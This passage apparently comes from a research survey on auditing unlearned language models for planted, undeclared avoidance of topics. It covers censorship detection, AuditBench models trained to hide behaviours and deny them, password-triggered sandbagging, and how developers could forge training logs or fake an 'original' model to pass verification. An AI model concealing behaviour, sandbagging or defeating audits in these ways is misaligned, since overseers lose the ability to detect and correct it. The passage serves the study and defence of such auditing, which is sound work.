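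Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked each model directly whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate or biased, balanced accuracy fell to 75.3% for Qwen3-32B and to 34.4%, worse than guessing, for the smaller model. Simple classifiers that used the models' activations scored 71.3% and 82.7%. The researchers trained these classifiers on unrelated true statements, paired with instructions to be either honest or deceptive. Running them takes much less compute than asking the model for a written judgement.

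With these methods, an auditor who asked about the right subject would not need a list of correct facts to spot a false answer.

### The questions that were left out

These results under-represent subjects that Qwen3-32B always refuses to discuss, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the model sometimes answered falsely and sometimes truthfully. In the selection round, a false answer scored 0, a refusal 50 and a correct answer 100. A question that the model always refused therefore averaged 50, and the researchers replaced it with questions that drew false answers.

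Including more of those subjects would have lowered the models' starting scores and might have changed which method did best. The researchers expect that deleting the activation direction that controls refusal would have largely removed the censorship on such questions. On the questions they did use, this method raised recovery to 85.7% for Qwen3-32B but only to 42.5% for the smaller model.

### Finding forbidden topics without a list

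Casademunt and colleagues knew in advance which subjects Chinese models censor. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to find such subjects without that knowledge. Their program, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, writes the start of the model's reply, such as a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics, and has the model complete it. The crawler takes up to ten topics from each reply and discards duplicates, then has the model write six requests about each new topic and try to answer them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the crawler keeps the topic and uses it to search for more.

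The researchers first tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published the data used to train it to refuse. Those data cover 36 topics, and the paper reports that the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, although the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler had little advantage on this model.

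The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama-3.3-70B that DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning. It found refusals on Taiwan, human rights, the Chinese political system and other sensitive subjects that asking the model directly had missed. Llama itself answered on these subjects, so the refusals must have arisen during DeepSeek's fine-tuning. Casademunt and colleagues left this model out of their study because it produced far fewer falsehoods than the original DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have passed on some of the original's refusals but less of its tendency to give false answers.

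Rager and colleagues also tested a "decensored" version of DeepSeek-R1-70B from the company Perplexity. Perplexity's own tests had found no political censorship in the model. But after quantization to 8 bits, which rounds the weights, it refused ten groups of topics that the unquantized version did not refuse. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service was running the quantized version, and the company fixed the problem in April 2025. Quantization can therefore bring back avoidance, as well as knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, so an auditor needs to test the version that customers use.

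The crawler only detects refusals, so it would miss a supplier's model that answered questions about a phone's faults by denying them. It also needs a service that lets the user write the start of the model's reply, which most commercial providers do not offer. Because the crawl spreads from one sensitive topic to the next, it may never reach an ordinary topic like phone batteries.

### Comparing a model with a trusted one

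Another approach is to look for inputs that a suspect model processes in an unusual way. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, begin with a public model that they assume to be clean. They train it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If these prompts never set off the hidden behaviour, the copy does not learn it. The two models should then agree on most inputs and differ where the suspect does something unusual. For a new prompt x, the score is

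s(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity between the two models' activations)

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts and measured how many standard deviations each group's average score was above the average for ordinary prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the group about politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out at 5.0 standard deviations. On DeepSeek-7B, it reached only 0.85, and none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. For eight models with planted backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205.

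The program was not told what to look for, but someone had to include prompts about Chinese politics in the pool. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that the comparison cannot establish intent, because any two models with different training will handle some sensitive prompts differently.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare pairs of models from different developers in more detail. They feed both models the same text and learn a dictionary of features, which are recurring patterns in the activations, reserving part of the dictionary for each model. A language model then describes the features, and the researchers strengthen or weaken the interesting ones to see what changes.

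Researchers who compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. The feature appeared every time the researchers repeated the training. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, but it appeared less consistently.

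The researchers had expected to find political features because of Rager and colleagues' results, but they had not expected a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that makes it refuse requests for copyrighted text. The copyright feature is therefore better evidence than the political ones that the method can uncover avoidance nobody suspected. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text instead of reciting it, so ending a refusal does not prove that the model knew the answer.

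An auditor using the method would also have to work out which features matter, because most of those it assigned to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the rest came from deliberate training or from the data.

### When a model stops refusing

An audit that counts refusals may miss censorship in the answers a model does give. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese and had a judge model rate from 1 to 5 how closely their answers followed the party line. Qwen3-8B (April 2025) refused four questions and averaged 4.83 on the rest. Two Qwen3.5 models (February 2026) refused none and averaged 5.00.

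This test is small, and refusals had not been falling steadily, since an earlier Qwen model refused only one question. Two answers from one of the newer models were also short scripted replies that resembled refusals. The ratings may also be too harsh. On another set of answers, a similar judge labelled 45% as evasive, while a human reader labelled 16%. But Casademunt and colleagues also found false statements more often than refusals, using different questions and a different scoring method.

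Avoidance can also depend on the language of the question. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's questions in English, but refused some of them in Chinese. Liu and colleagues also found that models were more likely to deflect a question in Chinese when they would openly refuse it in English. An auditor who tested only in English could miss avoidance that many users encounter.

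### What carries over to unlearned models

Frank argues that censorship training changes when a model uses its knowledge but leaves the knowledge itself in place. To test this, Frank removed the direction in the models' activations that distinguishes politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones. This ended refusals in all four models tested, but in three of them combined, fully accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32.

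The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, began to make things up. It confused Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and only 1% of its answers were accurate. An auditor who stopped there might have concluded that the model no longer contained the facts. But Jiralerspong and Bricken got more truthful answers from the same model by weakening a different direction, which suggests that a poorly chosen intervention can hide the knowledge it is meant to reveal.

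Casademunt and colleagues had a big advantage over someone auditing an unlearned model, because their models sometimes gave true answers when asked normally, which showed that the knowledge was there. A thoroughly unlearned model may not provide this evidence, because its ordinary answers may be no more accurate than guesses.

The methods that change only the prompt may therefore be less effective after unlearning. Self-judgement may also fail, because it relies on the model's knowledge of the truth, and a model unlearned with inverted facts might judge them correct. This is uncertain because Casademunt and colleagues did not test unlearned models. Fine-tuning on unrelated material is more likely to work on unlearned models, since Łucki and colleagues restored much of one such model's accuracy with only ten harmless examples.

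Unlearning may be easier to notice in another way. Ashok and colleagues used short stories on unrelated subjects to identify, with more than 95% accuracy, test models that had been trained to hide a topic. They could not detect large models that had only been told to hide one.

One test design from censorship research doesn't require evidence of hidden knowledge. Liu and colleagues gave models the same political request several times, changing only whether it concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models refused the version about China more often. An auditor could similarly ask identical questions about many companies' products and look for a product that gets unusual answers. Spillover would make this harder, because if the model had become vague about every phone's battery, the auditor would see no difference between brands.

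A difference would not show what caused it either. Frank tested 38 models on questions about China and matched questions about Western events. Amazon's Nova avoided the questions about China 38 percentage points more often than the Western ones, a larger gap than most of the Chinese models showed. Frank suggests that Nova may have learned this from its training data.

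## Can tests of the model tell legitimate removal from planted avoidance?

Tests of the model alone cannot tell legitimate removal from planted avoidance. They can show which topics a model avoids, and an auditor can compare those topics with the ones the developer says it removed. If the model avoids a topic that isn't on the developer's list, the developer needs to explain why, but the avoidance may be accidental.

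### Why the mechanism carries no mark of intent

Suppose two developers start from the same public model and make it forget the battery fires in one firm's phones, using the same software, examples, settings and random numbers. One is obeying a court order and announces the removal. The other does it secretly as a favour to the firm. The resulting weights could be identical, in which case no test of weights, activations or answers could tell the first developer's legitimate removal from the second's planted avoidance.

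The argument also holds when the files differ. A developer's purpose affects the new weights only through choices such as the forget set, the retain set, the target response and the training settings. For anyone who already knows those choices, the weights add nothing about the purpose:

P(purpose | weights, choices) = P(purpose | choices)

A test can therefore help only by revealing what the developer chose. Two of the three conditions for a legitimate removal, authority and disclosure, concern people and documents. Checking the third, that the effects stay within the declared scope, requires comparing the model with a document.

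*PreUnlearn* comes close to testing this argument. The researchers sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They ran each unlearning method on all 100 sets with the same starting model and settings, so only the content differed. For Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, perplexity rose on average to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages about the same subject and 2.4 times on passages about other subjects. All 100 removals were done for research, so the experiment could not have shown whether intent leaves a mark. But it shows that one procedure does the same kind of damage around whatever subject it is given.

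Software security has a similar problem. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon define a backdoor as something a program's maker put there intentionally and its users do not know about. They distinguish the system the developer had in mind, the system that exists and the system the user expects. An analyst who takes a program apart may find a hidden password and show that no user expected it. To call it a backdoor, the analyst must also show that it was part of the system the developer had in mind, for example from the history of changes to the code. Many manufacturers say such features are accidents or leftover debugging tools. Thomas and Francillon allow that the parts of a backdoor can sometimes hint at intent when the change history is unavailable.

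### Comparing avoided topics with the declared scope

For a language model, the declared scope of removal describes which gaps a user should expect. An auditor can list the topics the model avoids, cross out those the declaration covers and investigate the rest. If a supplier declares that it removed hazardous virology, and the auditor finds gaps on virology, vaccines and one firm's battery fires, the auditor can cross out virology. The gap on vaccines is probably a side effect of removing a neighbouring subject, but the gap on battery fires needs another explanation.

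Rager and colleagues made part of this comparison when they checked their crawler's results against the published list of topics that Tulu-3 learned to refuse. Their experience suggests that the comparison requires care. An early version of the crawler put each topic into a stock question such as "What do you think of [topic]?" It found refusals on openly sensitive subjects but missed those that depended on the kind of request, such as incomplete requests or questions about the model's personal preferences. They caught these only after having the model write full requests about each topic.

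They also had trouble deciding when two topics were the same. A program that measures similarity in meaning sometimes scored an unrelated but equally abstract phrase above a related, more specific one. No single cut-off score worked, so they had a language model group the topics. An auditor would have the same trouble deciding whether "vaccine side effects" falls under "hazardous virology".

A dishonest supplier could exploit this by declaring a very broad scope. "Unverified allegations about companies", for instance, would cover the battery fires without mentioning them. Honest developers may also need broad categories, since listing the people whose records they had removed would defeat the purpose of removing them. A customer can at least see that a declaration is broad and ask what it includes.

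### A convenient target

The auditor may find that the undeclared avoidance benefits the supplier. In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made an unapproved change to the prompt. Although the case involved a prompt change rather than unlearning, it shows the limits of such a clue. People suspected the block was deliberate because of whom it protected, and by the company's account they were right. But Grok's answers could not have shown who made the change or whether anyone had approved it.

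Damage that is convenient for the supplier is stronger evidence of planting when accidental damage would rarely be convenient. Suppose an auditor tests a model on 500 firms, and the supplier has business ties with 50 of them. If unlearning accidentally damaged knowledge of one firm at random, it would hit a business partner one time in ten. Finding that the affected firm is a partner therefore multiplies the odds that the avoidance was planted by at most ten. This multiplier shrinks if the auditor also counts investors, advertisers and political allies as convenient targets.

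### False answers

Ordinary unlearning also produces falsehoods, so a model's confident denial of a phone's faults doesn't prove that avoidance was planted, even though it looks more dishonest than a refusal to discuss them. Gu and colleagues tested nine existing unlearning methods and found that none met their standard of honesty. They call a response dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs forgotten knowledge, makes up a substitute for it, or stops refusing when the user rephrases the question. All three conditions depend only on the model's answers, so a model can meet them whatever its developer intended.

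The direction of the errors might be more informative, although ignorance can also produce errors that favour the firm. Most products never catch fire and are never recalled, so a model that has lost the reports of a phone's recall will probably guess that there was none. Some of its other wrong answers about the phone should still be unflattering, but 20 wrong answers out of 20 in the firm's favour would not be enough to show that somebody had written the denials. The auditor would also have to ask about comparable products that were absent from the model's training data. If the model is less confident about those than about the suspect phone, ignorance is a poor explanation.

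### Avoidance that depends on context

If a model discusses a topic in some contexts and avoids it in others, somebody may have designed it that way for a legitimate reason. *SudoLM* (2024) describes a way for a model's owner to restrict certain knowledge to users with the right credential. In one test, the researchers protected the facts about 10% of TOFU's invented authors and left the rest open to everyone. A company could protect its confidential information this way, and an auditor without the credential would see a model that seems to have unlearned it.

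Shang and colleagues found that an unlearned model can pass standard checks while the knowledge stays available under certain conditions. This also makes a clean test less reassuring.

Missing reasoning can also mislead an auditor. DeepSeek-R1-70B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it often skips this step when it refuses a politically sensitive question. In a balanced set of 300 responses, Rager and colleagues found that the reasoning was missing from 96% of refusals. But only 60% of the responses without reasoning were refusals, and the rest included short answers to harmless questions. When they forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

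### Innocent spillover

Undeclared avoidance may also be an unplanned side effect. A removal that extends beyond its declared scope fails one condition of legitimacy, but that doesn't mean anyone planted the extra avoidance.

An auditor could try to estimate how much spillover to expect. *PreUnlearn* defines a damage ratio for any set of texts outside the forget set:

ρ = log(perplexity after ÷ perplexity before, on the other texts) / log(perplexity after ÷ perplexity before, on the forget set)

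If perplexity quadruples on the forget set and doubles on the other texts, ρ is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. A value near 0 means that the damage was almost entirely confined to the forget set, and a value above 1 means that perplexity rose by a larger factor on the other texts than on the forget set.

The researchers then tried to predict ρ before unlearning, using measurements such as how close the two sets of texts are in meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, their best program explained 82% of the variation in ρ when tested on subjects left out of its training. In a separate test on one further subject, the best result was 71%. With a similar program, an auditor could estimate how much an honest removal of virology should damage a model's knowledge of phones, and look more closely if the real damage is much larger. The auditor would need the original model and the forget set, or a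 good imitation of the forget set.

Even unexpectedly large damage would not prove that the developer planned it. In the attack that Li and colleagues demonstrated, an outsider intended the harm and the developer only carried out valid requests. Honest users could cause similar damage by accident.

### How many flagged models would be guilty?

None of these signs is conclusive by itself, so an auditor has to estimate the probability that avoidance was planted, which depends on how common planted avoidance is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made a similar point about programs that watch computer systems for break-ins. Because break-ins are rare, even a program with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than real ones.

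The following example uses invented numbers. Out of 1,000 models, 200 have had a legitimate removal, 10 contain planted avoidance and 790 have had neither. A detector of unlearning traces flags 95% of the 210 unlearned models and 2% of the others. On average, it flags

- 190 models with a legitimate removal
- 9.5 models with planted avoidance
- 15.8 models with neither.

In total, the detector flags about 215 models, of which 4.4% contain planted avoidance. That share is up from 1% before the test only because the detector cleared most of the models that had never undergone unlearning. The ratio of planted to legitimate cases is still 1 to 20.

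A better unlearning detector would hardly help. If it flagged every unlearned model and never raised a false alarm, it would flag 210 models, and 4.8% of them would contain planted avoidance. Eliminating false alarms solves Axelsson's problem but not this one, because models with legitimate removals are also unlearned models, and the detector is right to flag them.

The auditor can improve on this by checking whether the supplier declared any removal. Suppose 4 of the 10 dishonest suppliers declare nothing, while the other 6 declare a removal to hide the planted avoidance. Among the flagged models without a declaration, 3.8 on average would contain planted avoidance and 15.8 would be false alarms. Planted cases would make up 19% of this group, even before the auditor looks for a single topic.

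For the other dishonest suppliers, the auditor has to find out which topics the model avoids and compare them with the declared scope. Suppose this check finds undeclared avoidance in 60% of the flagged models that contain it, and wrongly reports it in 5% of the other flagged models because of minor spillover or mistakes in matching topics.

| Stage | Planted avoidance | Legitimate removal | Neither | Share planted |
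|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 10 | 200 | 790 | 1.0% |
| Flagged by the trace detector | 9.5 | 190 | 15.8 | 4.4% |
| Undeclared avoidance also found | 5.7 | 9.5 | 0.8 | 36% |

The ratio of planted to legitimate cases has improved from 1:20 to 3:5, a factor of 12 (60% divided by 5%). Unlike the trace detector, the comparison can improve this ratio because it treats planted and legitimate cases differently.

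The auditor would still have to investigate 16 suppliers to catch about 6 dishonest ones, and would miss about 4 others. If spillover led the search to report undeclared avoidance in 20% of the legitimate removals instead of 5%, the final share would fall from 36% to 13%. The 60% is the most doubtful figure, because it holds only if auditors can usually find a hidden behaviour without knowing what it is.

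### AuditBench

Researchers have measured how often auditors succeed at this, though with other kinds of hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, withholding information from users who might harm animals, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

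Each behaviour has four versions of the model. Two learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from invented documents that described it. All four were then trained not to admit to it. One version in each pair was trained only on examples of good concealment. The other was also trained on examples of confessions to avoid, which made it more secretive.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers told it that the model had a planted behaviour but not which one. It could chat with the model and, in most tests, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any was right. They repeated each audit 16 times. The table shows average success rates for some of the 13 set-ups.

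| What the agent could use | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5 |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0 |
| Messages that the model writes in the user's place, prompted by a helper model | 53.2 |
| Openings of the model's own reply, written by a helper model | 51.6 |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9 |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

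The best tools needed no access to the model's activations, but they worked well only with a helper model that supplied many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly. In two thirds of the audits that offered raw-text completion, the agent never tried it. Honesty steering hurt the audits because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

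Success depended even more on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training in concealment. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

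A later tool did slightly better overall. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of one model, giving each a known behaviour, such as posing as a car mechanic who plays down safety problems. They then trained a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour. On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. The lead may be smaller than this, since Sheshadri and colleagues had reached 58% with raw-text completion. An auditor also needs the model's weights to attach the adapter, and many fine-tuned copies of the same base model to train it.

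These rates overstate the agent's reliability in one respect, because every model in AuditBench hides something and the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model. They may also understate its ability, because it can hardly find a behaviour that the model rarely shows. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out and did so clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B. However, the success rates above come from the Llama versions, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that all of those showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model.

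### Auditing games with human teams

In an auditing game, one group of researchers hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing how the model was made. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that secretly tried to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

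Shenoy and colleagues later tested their adapter on a reconstruction of that model. With the adapter, the model's answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of 52 habits that served the objective, compared with 2 without it, but never stated the objective. An auditor may therefore get a model to describe many of its habits and still not learn why it has them.

The 2025 game had no harmless models, so it could not test for false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added some. Its red team prepared two sandbaggers, models that hide an ability during a test, and three harmless models. The sandbaggers imitated a weaker model unless a secret password was present. One did this on many tests and the other only on computer-security exercises. The red team also gave two of the harmless models odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of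 language, to make them look suspicious.

The blue team, which had to find the sandbaggers, first worked for 160 person-hours without being able to train the models. It could read their activations but relied mainly on their answers. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and the only model it considered fit for release was a sandbagger.

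In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It then judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored both sandbaggers' full ability on that test, but the team ran out of time to try this on every test. The same training sometimes improved a harmless model too, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging.

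Other work suggests that an audit's success depends heavily on whether the auditors know what to look for. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits of a model's answers missed a narrow hidden loyalty when the auditors did not know whom it served.

### How closely do these models resemble unlearned ones?

Most of the AuditBench models have learned to do something extra, whereas an unlearned model has learned to leave something out. The closest match to an unlearned model is the one that withholds information from users who might harm animals. It was among the easiest to catch, and the agent identified it in 60 of 64 audits using only ordinary chat. That is mildly encouraging, but concern for animals can come up in many conversations, while the faults of one firm's phones rarely would.

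The most successful tools may also suit AuditBench's models better than unlearned ones. When the models wrote the user's messages, some invented users who worked at Anthropic, a detail from their training data that revealed the condition for their excessive praise. Gradient ascent and NPO make the text in the forget set less likely, so the same technique might bring up an unlearned model's hidden topic less often than chance. An unlearned model may also be unable to describe its avoidance when questioned. AuditBench models often admitted to their behaviour before they were trained to conceal it, which suggests to Sheshadri and colleagues that the models were aware of it. RMU only disrupts a model's activations, and nothing in that process teaches the model a description of what it avoids.

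In another respect, unlearned models could be easier to audit than AuditBench's. Some unlearning methods make a model produce gibberish or damage its knowledge of neighbouring subjects, whereas the AuditBench researchers trained their models on ordinary conversations to keep them normal in most situations.

The sandbagging models are a better comparison, since they held knowledge they did not show. Taylor and colleagues warn that developers could cause sandbagging by mistake if they tried to remove a dangerous ability with shallow unlearning. With the introspection adapter attached, the two sandbagging models described sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that were not sandbagging. A single such response would roughly double the odds that a model is hiding an ability. In the invented example above, that would raise the ratio of planted to legitimate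 cases from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10 at best, and the ratio would not change if honestly unlearned models gave the same response as often.

The sandbagging game could not test that possibility because its rules excluded such models. A harmless model could lose no more than five percentage points on any test, and a model that had really lost its knowledge of virology would have exceeded that limit. Taylor and colleagues set the limit because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability, so they could not rule out that a weakened model was sandbagging. They dropped the computer-security test for two harmless models whose scores had fallen by about ten points.

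The auditors in these studies also had to find a hidden behaviour without a declared scope, whereas a customer who receives an unlearned model can at least start from the supplier's list. No published exercise seems to have given auditors such a list and asked them to separate honest removals from planted ones, so the 60% and 5% in the example remain guesses.

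## What would records of the unlearning process add?

Records could show which examples the developer used, which responses it trained the model to give and who approved the work. Tests of the finished model reveal this only indirectly, if at all. But the records come from the developer, so an auditor has to check that they are complete and that they describe the model on sale.

### The same weights from different data

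*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can prove from a model's weights what data its developer used, because different data can lead to the same weights.

A training program usually averages the changes from a batch of examples before it updates the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, and a batch contains a report of a phone fire, which alone would change the weights by (0.6, 0.2), and a recipe, which alone would change them by (0, 0.4). The average change is (0.3, 0.3). Two other texts with changes of (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5) have the same average, so training on them would produce the same weights.

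Thudi and colleagues imagine a developer that has promised to retrain a model without someone's data but secretly keeps the old model. As evidence, it offers a training log, which records the weights w_t at each step t and the batch x_t that the program used next. A verifier reruns each step and checks that

distance between w_(t+1) and step(w_t, x_t) ≤ ε

where step(w_t, x_t) is the result of the rerun. The tolerance ε has to be above zero because different computers round numbers slightly differently. The developer leaves the recorded weights alone and replaces each batch that contained the person's data with one that has nearly the same effect. The log passes, although the developer never retrained the model. Small errors do not add up, because each check starts again from the recorded weights.

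The researchers prove that such replacements exist under certain conditions. Training must average over batches, and the original and replacement data must be random samples from the same source. For a log of m steps, the chance that n replacement batches can reproduce every step to within 2ε is at least

[(1 − r)(1 − r^n)]^m, where r = σ² / (bε²)

Here b is the number of examples in a batch, and σ² measures how much the change to the model varies from one example to another. With 100 steps and plenty of replacement batches, an r of 0.01 gives a chance of at least 37%. Batches a hundred times larger raise this to 99%. The formula guarantees nothing once r reaches 1, so if σ² is 1 and ε is 0.001, any guarantee requires more than a million examples per batch.

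Much smaller batches were enough in an experiment with a simple handwritten-digit classifier. With 1,000 images per batch, Thudi and colleagues reproduced single training steps with an error of about 10^-6. The error stayed below 10^-4 even when they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. They do not settle how small an error a real verifier should demand.

A classifier learns much the same thing from one handwritten 7 as from another, but few other texts could replace a report that a particular phone caught fire. The experiment therefore does not show how easily a developer could fake a log for a language model, and the researchers leave that question to future work. The theorem also proves only that some datasets allow forgery.

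### What this means for approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning aims for a model close to one retrained without the forget set. Thudi and colleagues call this definition incorrect because a developer could change nothing and still claim success if the original model could also have come from training on other data.

That conclusion is stronger than the basic argument supports. Yoon and colleagues' definition compares how probable each model is under retraining, whereas a forged log shows only that training could have produced the weights. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could choose its batches so that the probabilities match too, but this changes the training procedure. The definition can still describe a good unlearning method, but a verifier can't tell from one finished model which method produced it.

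They conclude that the only claim an auditor can check is that the developer used a particular algorithm designed for outside inspection. Methods with mathematical guarantees are still useful if somebody checks that the developer ran them. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes a statistical condition on the model's outputs, which an auditor can test, in place of a comparison with a retrained model. However, Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean showed that a model can still hold knowledge in its weights when its outputs match those of a model that lacks it.

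Most of this literature concerns developers that remove less than they promised, whereas planted avoidance involves removing more. An auditor of the virology supplier therefore needs evidence that the forget set contained nothing besides virology, which is harder to provide than evidence that it contained virology.

### The forget set

If the supplier handed over its real forget set, the auditor could search it for the phone's name. Reports of battery fires among the virology papers would be strong evidence of undeclared unlearning. The file might also contain the target responses. If those included denials that the phone ever caught fire, they would be very hard to explain as an accident.

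A dishonest supplier would hand over only the virology examples. Even a complete file can mislead, because the proxy attack by Li and colleagues damaged knowledge of entities that no request named. *From Anchors to Supervision* describes other requests that look harmless but tie common words to the forgetting, which makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. A submitted file may also contain other people's data, which the requester has no right to remove.

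The paper's alternative, MAGE, needs only the name of the person or thing to forget. It questions the model repeatedly about that name, keeps the associations that recur, and turns them into a forget set. It also writes questions about related subjects that the model should still be able to answer. An auditor can check the name quickly, but then has to check the data MAGE generated from it. Even a short, clear request can cause considerable damage outside its scope. In a test on famous people with NPO, the model's score on the people to forget fell from 0.68 to 0.33, and its score on related knowledge fell from 0.69 to 0.40.

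### The original model

An auditor who has the original model can ask it and the unlearned model about viruses and phones and compare their answers. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) presents a statistical test from Google Research for whether two sets of observations come from different distributions. Such a test could help the auditor distinguish a real change in the models' answers about the phone from random variation, but it would not explain the change.

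The comparison would mislead an auditor if the supplier planted the avoidance first, saved that model as the "original" and then removed virology. Both versions would give the same evasive answers about the phone, and only the declared change would be visible. An auditor can rule this out if the supplier started from a public model, but a supplier that trained its own model holds the only copy of the real original.

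Some methods compare the two models to check that particular data are gone. *TAPE* (2025) does this for individual removal requests. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) measures how clearly the comparison separates forget-set examples from retain-set examples. It tested eleven unlearning methods and found that current techniques do not combine clear separation with good forgetting, intact general performance and protection against attempts to infer what the training data contained. It proposes training a clear signal into the unlearned model for auditors with internal access, then hiding that signal from people who see only the model's outputs.

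An auditor who used these methods on the virology examples would confirm the declared removal and learn nothing about the phone. Hiding the signal from customers also protects private data, but it could hide a trace that might have made them suspicious.

### A log that can be rerun

A log is more useful for unlearning than for full training because the run is much shorter. Eldan and Russinovich needed about an hour on one processor to make Llama forget Harry Potter, so an auditor could realistically repeat the whole run. If the run starts from a public model and ends at the weights the supplier delivered, the log covers everything in between. It would have to include the fire reports, unless the supplier had forged some entries.

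To forge these records, the supplier would need harmless-looking batches that push the weights in nearly the same direction as the fire reports. Matching every step of a log this way is a much stricter requirement than the proxy attack had to meet. Thudi and colleagues forged steps of ordinary training and did not try an unlearning run. Forgery may be difficult in this case, but no one has proved it impossible.

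Forbidding changes to the log would not solve the problem, they point out, because a developer can write a second log from scratch. A rule that a developer may train only once would be hard to enforce. A log that begins too late has the same weakness as a false original model.

### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography could let a supplier prove how it changed a model without publishing its files. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), a server proves that it updated the model with the stated algorithm and that the deleted data have stayed out of the training set since the request. It uses SNARKs, short proofs that a computation was carried out correctly, to verify the update, and a hash chain to show that the data stayed out. The chain is a series of digital fingerprints, each dependent on the one before, so nobody can alter an earlier entry unnoticed. The researchers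 implemented this for three kinds of unlearning, including retraining, and found that verifying the unlearning added little to the work of verifying the training.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) is designed to resist forgery. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024) describe another proposal, which relies on trusted hardware to enforce the proof, so the customer has to trust the hardware.

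With such a proof, the supplier could show that it ran the declared algorithm on a fixed but secret forget set. This wouldn't show that the removal was honest, because the set could include the fire reports. The supplier would also have to prove that the set contains nothing outside the declared scope. It could in principle prove that no text in the set mentions the phone's name. Proving that every text concerns hazardous virology is harder, because somebody has to define that topic precisely enough for a program to apply the definition. Neither proof would rule out a proxy removal.

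Thudi and colleagues see a related gap in verifiable computation. It can establish which data a developer used in a calculation, but not whether the developer chose them honestly. They think an auditor would also need to know where the data came from.

### Doubts about verification

A supplier could also offer the results of a published test as evidence. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such tests, warns that a model may pass one and fail another, so a supplier could publish only the favourable result. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing verification schemes into two types and shows how a dishonest supplier could pass both while keeping the information it claimed to have removed.

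In *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test that avoids some practical obstacles. It needs no retrained model for comparison, no large collection of specially trained models and no changes to the original training. The test is based on "proof of ignorance", the idea that a model should be able to demonstrate that it does not know something. After checking that the test was sound, they applied it to ten unlearning methods on six datasets.

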